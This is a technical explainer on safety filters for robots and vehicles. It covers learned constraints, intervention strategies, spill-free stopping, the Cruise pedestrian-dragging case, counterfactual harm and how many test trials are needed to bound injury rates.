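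The researchers set the similarity threshold with conformal calibration, using pairs of images that count as the same failure. For the real arm, they chose a threshold at which the filter should recognise at least 90% of such pairs. This assurance covers only whether the filter recognises a failure that is already visible, not the value function's predictions of whether the robot can still avoid a failure.

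In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter with 50 different pictures. From 250 starting states where the car could avoid the forbidden area, the fallback succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with 91% for a latent filter trained for one fixed area. They also compared their method with three fixed filters, each protecting one area, on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. When the picture showed chocolates between two of those areas, only the new filter detected the danger.

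A picture shows many things, and the software has to be told which ones matter. The world model's measure of similarity worked poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a better one from labels. For the arm, these labels recorded only where the objects were. If a user showed such a filter a cup of coffee next to a laptop and later moved the laptop, the filter would still protect the laptop's old position. The method also works only with images like those in the recordings, so users cannot use it to specify an entirely new kind of harm.

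### What gets lost in translation

Suppose a user tells the kitchen robot not to burn anyone, and the software translates this into "keep the pan at least 50 cm from people". The rule then gives the wrong answer in three of these four cases:

| Situation | Can it burn someone? | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cold pan passes 30 cm from the cook | No | No |
| A hot, empty pan passes 60 cm from the cook | No | Yes |
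| A pan of hot oil spills towards the cook from 60 cm away | Yes | Yes |
| The robot leaves a hot pan 60 cm away, and the cook grabs the handle | Yes | Yes |

Tsai and colleagues note that keeping a person safe may depend jointly on distance, force, temperature and the object the robot carries. Including these in a safety constraint requires more sensors and a more detailed model.

The distance a robot needs to stop without spilling oil from a pan depends on the pan's tilt. Suppose the pan has a radius of 14 cm and the oil is 2 cm below the rim. If the pan is level and the oil doesn't slosh, braking harder than about 1.4 m/s² pushes the oil over the rim. Staying below this limit raises the robot's stopping distance at 1 m/s from 35 to 46 cm. If the arm holds the pan tilted forward by 4 degrees, the limit drops to about 0.7 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 81 cm, so a fixed safe distance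 of 50 cm is not always enough.

CORE's language cannot express such a rule, since all four operators describe areas. Those areas can also differ from what the words suggest. AROUND widens an object's outline by a fixed number of pixels, and a pixel covers more floor the farther away the object is. With the real robot's camera, the border on each side of a wet floor sign is about 14 cm wide when the robot sees the sign from 3 m and 32 cm wide from 7 m, regardless of how far the water has spread.

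The barrier function's guarantee applies only to the translated rule, here the 50 cm rule or the 14 cm border, even if the user meant something else. Written rules are easier for people to check. An engineer who compares CORE's list of regions with the camera image can see at once that the wet floor sign is missing, an omission that would be much harder to find in the numbers of a latent state.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

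Some rules are easier to show than to put into words. *Inverse constraint learning* infers what a person was avoiding from demonstrations, such as a few hundred trips steering the robot around the kitchen. The software is given what the task rewards, such as a short route, and looks for rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator never chose. If the quickest way to the table crosses the rug and the person always steers the robot around it, the rug is probably forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an early version of this method, divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that is consistent with the safe demonstrations.

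*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning a constraint from demonstrations recovers the unsafe set, also called the backward reachable tube, rather than the failure set. A demonstrator who always avoids failure also avoids every state from which failure is inevitable. No algorithm can therefore distinguish demonstrations by someone who avoids only the failure set from demonstrations by someone who avoids the whole unsafe set.

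To see what the software learns, let ρ_E(s) be how often the demonstrator visits a state s, and ρ_L(s) how often a learner visits it when nothing is forbidden. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

In the unsafe set, ρ_E is zero and the score is infinite, so the software marks these states as forbidden. Everywhere else the score is finite, provided the demonstrator visits every safe state at least occasionally. In practice, demonstrations miss some safe states, and the software may treat those as forbidden too.

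The unsafe set depends on how well the robot can brake, so the learned rule does too. Suppose two kitchen robots have the same brakes, but one is four times as heavy. If the light robot can brake at 4 m/s², the heavy one can brake at only 1 m/s². Not counting reaction time, the light robot needs 12.5 cm to stop from 1 m/s, and the heavy one needs 50 cm.

If the demonstrator steers the heavy robot, the software learns to stay 50 cm from people at that speed. This rule is safe but needlessly strict for the light robot. If a filter uses the light robot's rule on the heavy robot, the heavy robot starts to brake only 12.5 cm from the person and hits them at 0.87 m/s.

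The designer can avoid this collision by treating the learned set as a new failure set and computing the heavy robot's unsafe set from it. The calculation gives the correct 50 cm here, but Qadri and colleagues show that the result can be too cautious in other cases, because the learned set already contains some of the first robot's stopping distance. The calculation also cannot remove the excess caution when a rule is transferred from the heavy robot to the light one.

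The researchers tested the main claim on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for an agile version and for a sluggish one. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the unsafe set they had computed on a grid, and the sluggish car's was larger. They supported their conclusions about moving a constraint from one robot to another with mathematical arguments but did not test them in an experiment.

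Qadri and colleagues also explain that this is easy to miss because earlier studies often used agile robots, whose unsafe set is almost the same as the failure set. To recover the failure set, they suggest collecting demonstrations on robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the two kitchen robots, this method would still give the light robot's 12.5 cm, and only demonstrations on a robot that stops almost instantly would show that the person was avoiding contact.

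## Choosing when to intervene and what to do instead

Once a filter has a constraint, whether from a formula, a camera or a demonstrator, it has to handle commands that would violate that constraint. The designer decides how the filter intervenes, how early, and which action replaces the rejected command. A poor choice can injure someone even if the constraint is right.

### Three kinds of filter

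A *switching filter* allows a command if it would lead to a state inside the safe set, and otherwise runs the fallback. The latent filters work this way, using a threshold on the reachability value V as the boundary of the safe set.

A *minimal-change filter* looks for the allowed command u closest to the proposed command u_task:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where the constraint is the barrier condition, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge.

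A *backup-plan filter* accepts a command only if it can find a plan that starts from the next state, avoids failure and ends in a state the robot can hold, such as a standstill. The filter stores that plan, and the robot carries it out if the filter finds no plan for the next command.

Suppose the kitchen robot drives at 1 m/s towards a cook who is standing still, on a dry floor and with no reaction time. A switching filter starts braking when the gap is 25 cm, at the full 2 m/s². A minimal-change filter that uses the verified function h = d − v²/4 and a gain of 1 per second starts braking at 1.25 m and peaks at about 0.6 m/s². With a gain of 10, it starts at 35 cm and brakes almost as hard as the switching filter. A backup-plan filter whose only plan is full braking also acts at 25 cm. In a wider aisle, it could let the robot continue past that point, because swerving would be another valid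 plan.

| Filter | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A correct safe set and a fallback that works everywhere on its edge | It acts late and at full force, and an error in the safe set leaves no room to recover |
| Minimal change | A verified barrier function and a motion model that is linear in the command | No command may satisfy the condition, or the robot may stall in front of an obstacle it could drive around |
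| Backup plan | A model fast enough to simulate plans in every control cycle, and a final state the robot can hold | The search may miss a plan that exists, or the plan may rest on a wrong prediction |

Abrupt switching is a particular problem for a robot that carries liquid. By the standard formula for sloshing, oil 3 cm deep in a pan with a radius of 14 cm swings back and forth about once every 0.9 s. If the cook keeps stepping forward and back so that the filter brakes and releases the robot at roughly that rate, each intervention adds to the wave that the previous one started.

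### Bounding needless overrides

A latent filter may block safe actions because its encoder has discarded the information that distinguishes them from unsafe ones. A backup-plan filter blocks safe actions because it can't try every plan. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) sets a limit on this second effect.

Their filter simulates the proposed command and then draws N random command sequences from the state that follows. A single safe sequence is enough to accept the command. If all N fail, the filter overrides it. The theorem states that after an override, with confidence 1 − β, the chance that one more draw would be safe is at most ε, provided that

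N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 draws. The idea behind the theorem is that if one draw in ten were safe, 757 failures in a row would practically never happen.

This bound does not limit how often the filter overrides needlessly. Suppose the cook steps out and only one sequence in a thousand, a tight swerve, avoids a collision. About 47% of the time, the filter misses that sequence in all 757 draws and overrides a command that was still safe. The bound still holds in those cases because one in a thousand is far below one in ten. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how the filter draws its sequences and is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

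How the filter samples possible sequences affects how often it intervenes. Park and colleagues spread their samples around 12 candidate sequences that repel each other, so that some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. They compared this with an established method that concentrates all samples around a single candidate. Over a grid of positions in a simulated obstacle course, the single-candidate filter intervened at 5,730 positions and the 12-candidate filter at 4,672. Taking ten times as many samples reduced the 12-candidate filter's interventions only to 4,549. In one run, the single-candidate filter left the robot stuck in front of the obstacles.

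They also tested the filter at a simulated road junction without traffic lights, in 100 cases for each number of vehicles:

| Vehicles | Collisions without filter | Cases in which the filter intervened | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 0 |

With five vehicles, the filter intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway. The extra interventions may be acceptable to prevent 15 crashes, as long as the interventions are harmless. The safety proof assumes that the motion model is exact, that the filter accepts the first command, and that every stored plan is long enough to end in a state the robot can hold.

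### How early to act

A designer can make any of these filters act earlier by raising the threshold. Acting later gives the task program more freedom but leaves less room for delays and errors in the model.

With its usual reaction time of 0.1 s, the kitchen robot needs 35 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If a software update adds another 0.1 s, the robot travels 10 cm further before the brakes take effect, so it needs 45 cm. If the threshold stays at 35 cm, the robot has only 15 cm left for braking, needs 25 cm, and hits the cook at 0.63 m/s. If the cook is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 26 cm during the added delay, because both are moving.

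The table gives the error that each threshold can absorb when the cook stands still. Each row covers one of the two errors, not both at once:

| Gap at which the filter acts | Extra delay it can absorb | Weakest braking it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | None | 2.0 m/s² |
| 45 cm | 0.10 s | 1.4 m/s² |
| 60 cm | 0.25 s | 1.0 m/s² |

An engineer has to measure the whole delay, from a change in the scene to a change in the robot's motion. Tsai and colleagues include perception, neural network computing time, the controller's update interval and any movements the robot has already committed to. They note that sending commands at a high rate does not by itself make this delay short.

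A very early threshold can add risk because it causes more interventions, and an intervention can injure someone who was in no danger. How far to raise the threshold depends on the fallback. If the robot can stop gently with an empty gripper, a false alarm delays it by only a second or two, but the designer has to count false alarms as a separate hazard if stopping throws hot oil.

### Constraints that conflict

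The robot may be able to satisfy either of two constraints but not both. Suppose the kitchen robot can change its speed instantly and has a wall 10 cm behind it. The cook walks towards it at 0.5 m/s from 30 cm away. With a gain of 1 per second, the gap to the cook may shrink at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s or faster. The same rule for the wall limits its backward speed to 0.1 m/s. No speed satisfies both constraints, so the minimal-change filter has no command to send.

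Engineers often prevent this breakdown by *softening* the constraints, which lets the filter violate them but penalizes each violation. If the penalty is the square of each violation and both are weighted equally, the robot backs away at 0.15 m/s and breaks both rules. If violating the cook's distance is weighted a hundred times as heavily, the robot backs away at almost 0.2 m/s and risks bumping the wall. The software now always returns an answer, but the theorem no longer applies. The weights determine who or what gets hit, so they deserve as much scrutiny as the constraints.

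Other filters stop the robot or repeat the last valid command. A backup-plan filter has a better fallback, because it checks each plan against all the constraints together and still has the stored plan if it finds no new one. The stored plan can also fail if the cook does something the model did not predict. With reachability analysis, the designer has to put collisions with the wall and with the cook into one failure set and compute a single unsafe set. Two safe sets computed separately may overlap in states from which the robot can avoid either the wall or the cook, but not both.

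The pan creates this kind of conflict even without a wall. At 1 m/s and 40 cm from the cook, the robot has 30 cm left after its reaction time and must brake at 1.7 m/s² or harder to avoid contact. But a level pan spills above 1.4 m/s² even if the oil doesn't slosh. When braking starts abruptly, the oil's surface tilts to about twice the slope it would settle at, which halves the limit to 0.7 m/s² and raises the total stopping distance to 81 cm.

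Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, built an emergency stop designed to avoid spills. Their controller models the liquid as a pendulum hanging from the moving container, with the liquid's surface always at right angles to the rod. It plans the next two seconds of motion twenty times a second, looking for the fastest stop that keeps the surface within a chosen angle of the container. The plan must stay within the arm's speed and acceleration limits, but it can exceed the sloshing limit at a heavy penalty.

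They tested it on a Franka arm that carried an open cylinder of water and had to stop from about 0.5 m/s. Without the liquid model, the arm stopped in 0.72 s and the water's surface tilted by 26.4 degrees. With the model, it stopped in 0.99 s and the surface tilted by 5.0 degrees, the limit they had set. The oil in the kitchen robot's pan is 2 cm below the rim. A tilt of 26.4 degrees would raise the oil 7 cm at the edge, well over the rim, while a tilt of 5 degrees would raise it 1.2 cm.

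At another point in the movement, the liquid model reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees and the arm stopped just as quickly, so a gentler stop is not always slower. The method also tolerates some error in the model. When the researchers made the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt reached 7.7 degrees.

For a kitchen, the controller's most important limitation is that it assumes the arm can move in any direction while it stops and treats all directions as equally hazardous, so it could swing the pan towards the cook to keep the oil level. Hynninen and Kyrki identify this as future work. The longer stop must also begin earlier, so a filter that uses it needs a threshold based on 0.99 s rather than 0.72 s.

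### Letting go and falling over

Cutting the power can be worse than braking. If the gripper opens when it loses power, the 2 kg pan drops 90 cm, reaches the floor at 4.2 m/s and delivers almost 18 J to a foot in the way, as well as burning it. If the gripper stays closed, it holds the pan but would also hold a trapped finger. The designer cannot choose one response for every emergency, because the right one depends on what the gripper is holding.

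Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot that gives up a task while holding a full container still has to steady the container or put it down. They call it *safe noncompletion* when the task fails but nobody is hurt. Refusing the next command doesn't achieve this if the robot is already moving with a load.

ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that stay upright only through active control and so fall over when they lose power. It was still a working draft in 2025. Carmakers already use the idea of a *minimum risk condition*, a state with acceptable remaining risk that a vehicle must reach after a fault, such as being stopped at the roadside. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to humanoids in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*.

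Researchers simulate the fallback from many states of the robot's normal work and record whether it reaches a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. They train a neural network on the results to predict the chance of success. At run time, the robot starts the fallback as soon as the predicted chance drops below a threshold, so that it stops while it still can. Most states in normal work are easy to stop from, so the researchers concentrate their simulations near the boundary between success and failure, where the network makes the most mistakes.

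The result holds only for the simulated fallback and for a known task and environment. That fallback ends with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil would need a different final posture, and its designer would have to repeat the simulations with the new fallback and the load.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, study how a humanoid robot should respond after someone presses the emergency stop. Trying to stop upright when that is no longer possible can cause a worse fall than a controlled one. They trained a stopping policy and two networks that predict whether it will succeed. One network learned from the outcomes of simulated stops, and the other learned a reachability value based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop only if both networks predict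 success over several consecutive control steps. Otherwise it goes into a damped fall, in which its joints resist movement as it falls.

The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts taken from recordings of human movement. It became less reliable at higher speeds, with a limit of around 2 to 3 m/s. The combined rule wrongly approved 3.89% of the states in which a stop would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct.

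Those figures leave out the stops that the rule rejected needlessly. If both percentages refer to the same 179,650 starts, the rule approved only about 113,000 of them, although the robot could have stopped in 173,000. The rule would then have made the robot fall in roughly a third of the cases in which it could have remained standing. That choice makes sense if a damped fall does little damage, but it may not make sense next to a person, and neither network accounts for people nearby. The networks also receive no information about the robot's arms, so they would not react if the robot were holding a pan at arm's length.

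### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

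In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise explained that after a collision its software chose whether to pull out of traffic or stay put, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The filing describes the defect as the car attempting its fallback, pulling over, when it should have remained stationary. This could happen after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

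Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision. The software then misclassified the car's own collision with her as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged its own position.

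In terms of a filter's guarantee, the fallback was safe only if the state estimate was right, and it was wrong. Pulling over after a side impact gets a car's passengers out of traffic, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Staying put would have been safer here because it did not depend on knowing where she was.

The public evidence comes largely from Cruise. The company commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which includes Exponent's technical analysis, and Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of that analysis is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, but he is mainly concerned with what the report omits about General Motors' role. The technical analysis agrees with the recall filing, but Cruise wrote that filing.

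On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November (NHTSA, 2023).

A car should not always stop and stay where it is. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 cars with earlier software that sometimes made them brake unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that recall gives the risk as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely. A designer therefore needs to specify the condition for using each fallback and what the robot should do when it can't tell whether that condition holds. For example, before a car moves again after a collision, its software should have evidence that the space under and around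 the car is clear.

### A fallback that saves pilots

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system, which the Air Force developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The system is a backup-plan filter with a single plan, which is to roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about 5 g. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started this recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when the predicted path comes closer to the ground than a set margin.

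The calculation is similar to the kitchen robot's. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses roughly 450 m of height during a 5 g pull-up, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright. Each tenth of a second of delay adds another 18 m to the loss.

The developers ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and last avoid the ground. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would be dangerous in combat, or they would switch it off. It therefore waits until an attentive pilot would almost certainly have reacted.

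By 2019, the developers credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. In one incident in 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out while the instructor was calling on the student to recover.

This problem is easier than the kitchen robot's because the ground doesn't move and is mapped beforehand. One manoeuvre also works in almost every situation, and it rarely hurts anybody because a fighter pilot can withstand 5 g. The Cruise car's software, by contrast, had to recognise what had just happened before it could choose a fallback, and it chose wrongly.

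### Harm compared with what?

The Arizona pilot would almost certainly have died without the intervention, whereas the woman in San Francisco would have been better off if the Cruise car had stayed where it was. Both judgements compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this comparison into a definition in *Counterfactual Harm*. An action harms a person to the extent that they would have fared better under a default action:

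harm = max{0, U(default) − U(action)}

where U measures how well the person fares. The outcome of the default action is usually uncertain, so the definition averages over what could have happened, given everything known about the actual case.

Suppose the kitchen robot brakes hard, and a splash of oil burns the cook's hand. Call this an injury of severity 3, and a full collision with the hot pan 10. The default action is to let the proposed command through:

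| What the cook was about to do | Injury with braking | Injury without braking | Harm from braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the robot's path | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Step aside | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both cases end in the same state, with the robot at rest in front of a cook with a burned hand. Both count as failures if the failure set includes burns, and neither does if it includes only contact with the pan. No failure set over these states can separate the two cases, because membership in the set depends on the state the robot is in, while harm depends on how that state compares with one that never occurred.

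Average injury, like average cost, hides this difference. If nine out of ten interventions prevent a collision and the tenth is a false alarm, braking reduces the average injury from 9 to 3 but still harms one cook in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that learning systems that cannot reason about what would have happened had they acted differently will choose needlessly harmful policies after some changes in their environment.

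How harmful an intervention looks depends on the default it is compared with. Cruise's pullover did serious harm compared with remaining stationary, but it might look no worse than driving on as though nothing had happened. The designer has to justify the default separately, and for an intervention the natural candidates are doing nothing and the best other fallback available.

Simple comparison also gives odd answers when a second cause would have led to the same injury. Suppose the splash burns the cook, who was about to knock the same oil over their own hand a second later. The cook would have been burned anyway, so the formula counts this as no harm. For such cases, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) ask in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* whether the action actually caused the bad outcome, and whether that outcome is worse than a default level of well-being the person could expect. On their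 account, the robot harmed the cook.

A designer could try to build the comparison into the filter by adding the predicted result of not intervening to the robot's state. The filter would then need a reliable model of what the cook was about to do, which is among the hardest things for it to predict. The comparison is much easier in simulation, because an engineer can rerun the same case with the filter off, as Park and colleagues did for their road junction.

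## Testing the guarantee against physical outcomes

A filter's own records can't show whether it prevents injuries. If the robot brakes hard and splashes oil on the cook, the log still records a successful intervention. To measure how often the safety representation doesn't match actual harm, an engineer needs an instrument that detects injuries, or a good proxy for them, without relying on the robot's sensors or its safety predicate.

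### Comparing the predicate with an instrument

For the kitchen robot, the engineer could put a dummy at the counter and proceed as follows:

1. Choose an instrument for each injury on the list. Force sensors in the dummy's hands and chest measure blows, and temperature probes under a skin-like layer measure burns. In the wax study, a thermal camera played this role.
2. Decide before the first run which readings count as harm. For blows, the contact limits are a starting point. For burns, the threshold has to combine temperature and duration.
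3. Track the true positions of the pan and the dummy with external cameras, to check the robot's estimates.
4. Run the task with the filter on, include situations in which it has to intervene, and keep measuring for a while after the robot has stopped.
5. Sort the runs by what the robot logged and what the instruments measured.

Suppose the engineer stages 1,000 passes. These numbers are invented:

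| | No harm measured | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robot logged no failure | 940 | 12 |
| Robot logged a failure | 45 | 3 |

The robot logged no failure in 12 of the 15 passes in which the instruments recorded harm to the dummy, and the engineer should look at those 12 first. The log agrees with the instruments in 94.3% of all passes, but a log with no failures in it would agree in 98.5%.

The next step is to find out what went wrong in each of the 12, again with invented numbers:

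| Passes | What happened | Did the pan touch the dummy? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Hard braking threw oil onto the dummy | No | The failure set |
| 3 | The dummy's outstretched hand touched the pan | Yes, but the robot's estimate showed a gap | The shape the software gives a person |
| 2 | The dummy's hand touched the pan after the robot had put it down | Yes, after the filter had stopped checking | The period that the guarantee covers |

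In the seven splashes, every premise of the theorem held and the robot never entered the failure set. Better sensors or faster brakes would not have prevented those burns. In the three cases with the outstretched hand, the state estimate was wrong, so the theorem did not apply.

The 45 harmless passes that the robot logged as failures matter less, but they are still a problem. If most of them are brushed sleeves, the filter is braking to prevent harmless contact, and some of that braking may cause splashes.

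### What clean trials show

Now suppose the engineer fixes these faults and the next 20 passes cause no harm. If the true probability of harm is p per pass, the chance of n clean passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 passes, the bound is about 14%. For larger n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

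If the robot carries a hot pan past someone three times a day, it makes about 1,100 passes a year. The last column gives the number of injuries a year if the true rate were as high as the bound:

| Clean passes | Upper bound per pass | Injuries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 284 |
| 20 | 14% | 152 |
| 100 | 3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| 33,000 | 0.009% | 0.1 |

Kim notes that demonstrations of safe controllers typically rely on 10 to 100 trials. These are enough to show that a method can work, but too few to distinguish a robot that never burns anyone from one that burns someone every couple of weeks.

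A household might accept one burn in ten years. To support that bound, an engineer needs about 33,000 passes without harm, which takes 69 days at one pass a minute for eight hours a day. If one pass causes harm, the engineer needs about 52,000 passes in total to support the same bound. Strictly, the count starts again after every software update that could affect the result. A rate that one household accepts may still be too high for a manufacturer, because 100,000 such robots would burn 10,000 people a year.

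Industrial safety engineers work with even lower rates. Performance level "d" in ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, is often used for robot safety functions and allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that figure by testing alone, one robot would have to run without failure for about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components and from how the circuits back each other up. The calculated rate covers only faults in the safety function, so it excludes injuries that happen when the function works as designed, such as a burn caused by a brake.

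The statistics also hold only if the trials resemble real use and one trial doesn't affect the next. Random trials rarely contain the situations that matter most, which is how unverified barrier functions completed 100 runs without a collision. Suppose the cook steps out from behind the fridge door on one pass in 1,000. Three thousand random passes would include this about three times, but the engineer can stage it 300 times. If nobody gets hurt, the bound for this situation is 1%, and its contribution to the overall rate is at most 1% of 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. Staging saves a great deal of testing, but the result depends on the estimate of how often the cook steps out, and the method only works for situations the engineer has thought of.

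Recording margins helps too. A hundred clean passes in which the pan never came within 30 cm of the dummy are more reassuring than a hundred in which it often came within 2 cm, though both give the same bound.

### Setting a threshold from unsafe examples

Several latent filters use thresholds set by conformal calibration. Such a filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. The engineer wants a threshold that lets a new unsafe action through with probability at most δ.

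To set the threshold τ, the engineer takes n unsafe actions not used in training and sorts their scores. τ is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With δ = 0.05 and 19 unsafe actions, k is 1, so τ is the lowest score. A new unsafe action gets through only if it scores lower than all 19. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that its score is the lowest is at most 1 in 20.

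With fewer than 19 actions, k would be zero and there would be no threshold to choose. In general, the method needs n ≥ 1/δ − 1, so for δ = 0.001 the engineer has to record at least 999 unsafe actions, which in the pan example are spills.

The method works with any score, even a bad one, but a bad score makes the filter refuse more safe actions. For their maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded runs. At different values of δ, two of their filters refused these shares of the safe actions:

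| δ | Classifier on finished world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

A designer who tests only at 20% would see no difference between the two filters. At 0.2%, the first filter refuses two out of three safe actions.

The bound holds on average over all the sets of 19 actions that the engineer might have recorded, so the true rate for one particular set can be higher. With 19 actions, there is a 14% chance that the filter accepts more than 10% of unsafe actions, twice the stated level. With 199 actions and the same δ, that chance is below 1%.

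The bound also applies to one unsafe action at a time. If the task program proposes 20 unsafe actions on one trip and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 64%. As the block in the maze showed, an overall bound can also hide frequent misses of a rare kind of danger. An engineer who wants the bound to hold separately for spills and for contact with a child's hand needs at least 19 examples of each.

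The central assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded actions and the new one could have come in any order without changing their joint probabilities. The filter can break this assumption. If the engineer recorded the spills while the robot drove without a filter, then once the filter brakes and the oil sloshes, the task program proposes its next action from a state that rarely occurred in the recordings. A program that searches for a plan the filter will accept causes a further problem, because the unsafe plans it finds will tend to have low scores. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

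The natural remedy is to record new unsafe actions with the filter on and recalibrate. Each recalibration changes the threshold and therefore the robot's behavior, so the engineer has to repeat the process until the threshold settles, then test it on fresh runs.

### Correcting a wrong world model during use

Unlike a threshold set before deployment, the filter that Cao and Bansal published in September 2026 can respond when the floor gets slippery. It becomes more cautious when the encoder's latent states differ from the predicted ones, treating the distance between the two as the model's error and deriving a radius q from past errors. It then searches all latent states within q of the next prediction for the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene.

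The radius depends on a target α, the share of steps in which the error may be larger than q. The filter sets q so that a share αₜ of the past errors exceeds it, and adjusts αₜ after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01, which narrows it. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The radius starts at this limit, so the filter is most conservative before it has any data.

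In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded throws that had missed the bin and 20 that had gone in, under each of three conditions and with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter rescued few, while the new filter and the one by Seo and colleagues, which avoids unfamiliar situations, continued to work well. In the third condition, the world model received images delayed by ten steps, about 0.7 s, and the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

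The results are encouraging for a filter working with a wrong model, but with 20 throws per condition, even a perfect record would leave the 14% bound. The replays also followed fixed commands, so they don't show how a task program would respond to being interrupted. In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, the arm more often failed to finish after an intervention, because its policy had never learned to resume from that point. The new filter takes about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, but it is still fast enough for an arm that receives 15 commands a second.

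For a 10-second run with the settings used on the real arm, the accompanying theorem guarantees only that, with at least 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of the steps. It limits prediction errors, not the number of spills or collisions. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee and that the theorem assumes exchangeability, which fails if the recorded runs contain no recovery actions.

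### Looking for hazards that nobody listed

With all these methods, someone must define harm or recognise it in a recording. Hazard analysis is meant to extend the list of harms before anyone gets hurt. Huck and colleagues consider the procedures in ISO 12100 too generic for robots and point to two more structured methods that researchers have adapted.

In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team goes through each step of a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". *Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from a diagram of who controls what. For each command, the team asks how it could lead to harm. For the kitchen robot's brake command, the questions might bring up these cases:

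| Question about the command "brake" | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| What if the command doesn't come? | The pan hits the cook |
| What if it comes when it shouldn't? | Oil splashes on a cook who was in no danger |
| What if it comes too late? | The pan hits the cook at reduced speed |
| What if it ends too soon? | The robot starts again while the cook is still reaching across its path |

The second row contains the hazard that the distance predicate does not cover. The analysis includes this hazard because the question covers harm that the safety measure itself could cause.

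A simulated person can find cases that a team overlooks. The search by Huck and colleagues also uses near misses to guide the virtual worker. For each one, the software estimates the force a collision would have caused, compares it with the limit for that part of the body, and lowers the score as the distance grows. People who had not worked on the method designed the six flawed workplaces, so that the flaws would not be too easy to find.

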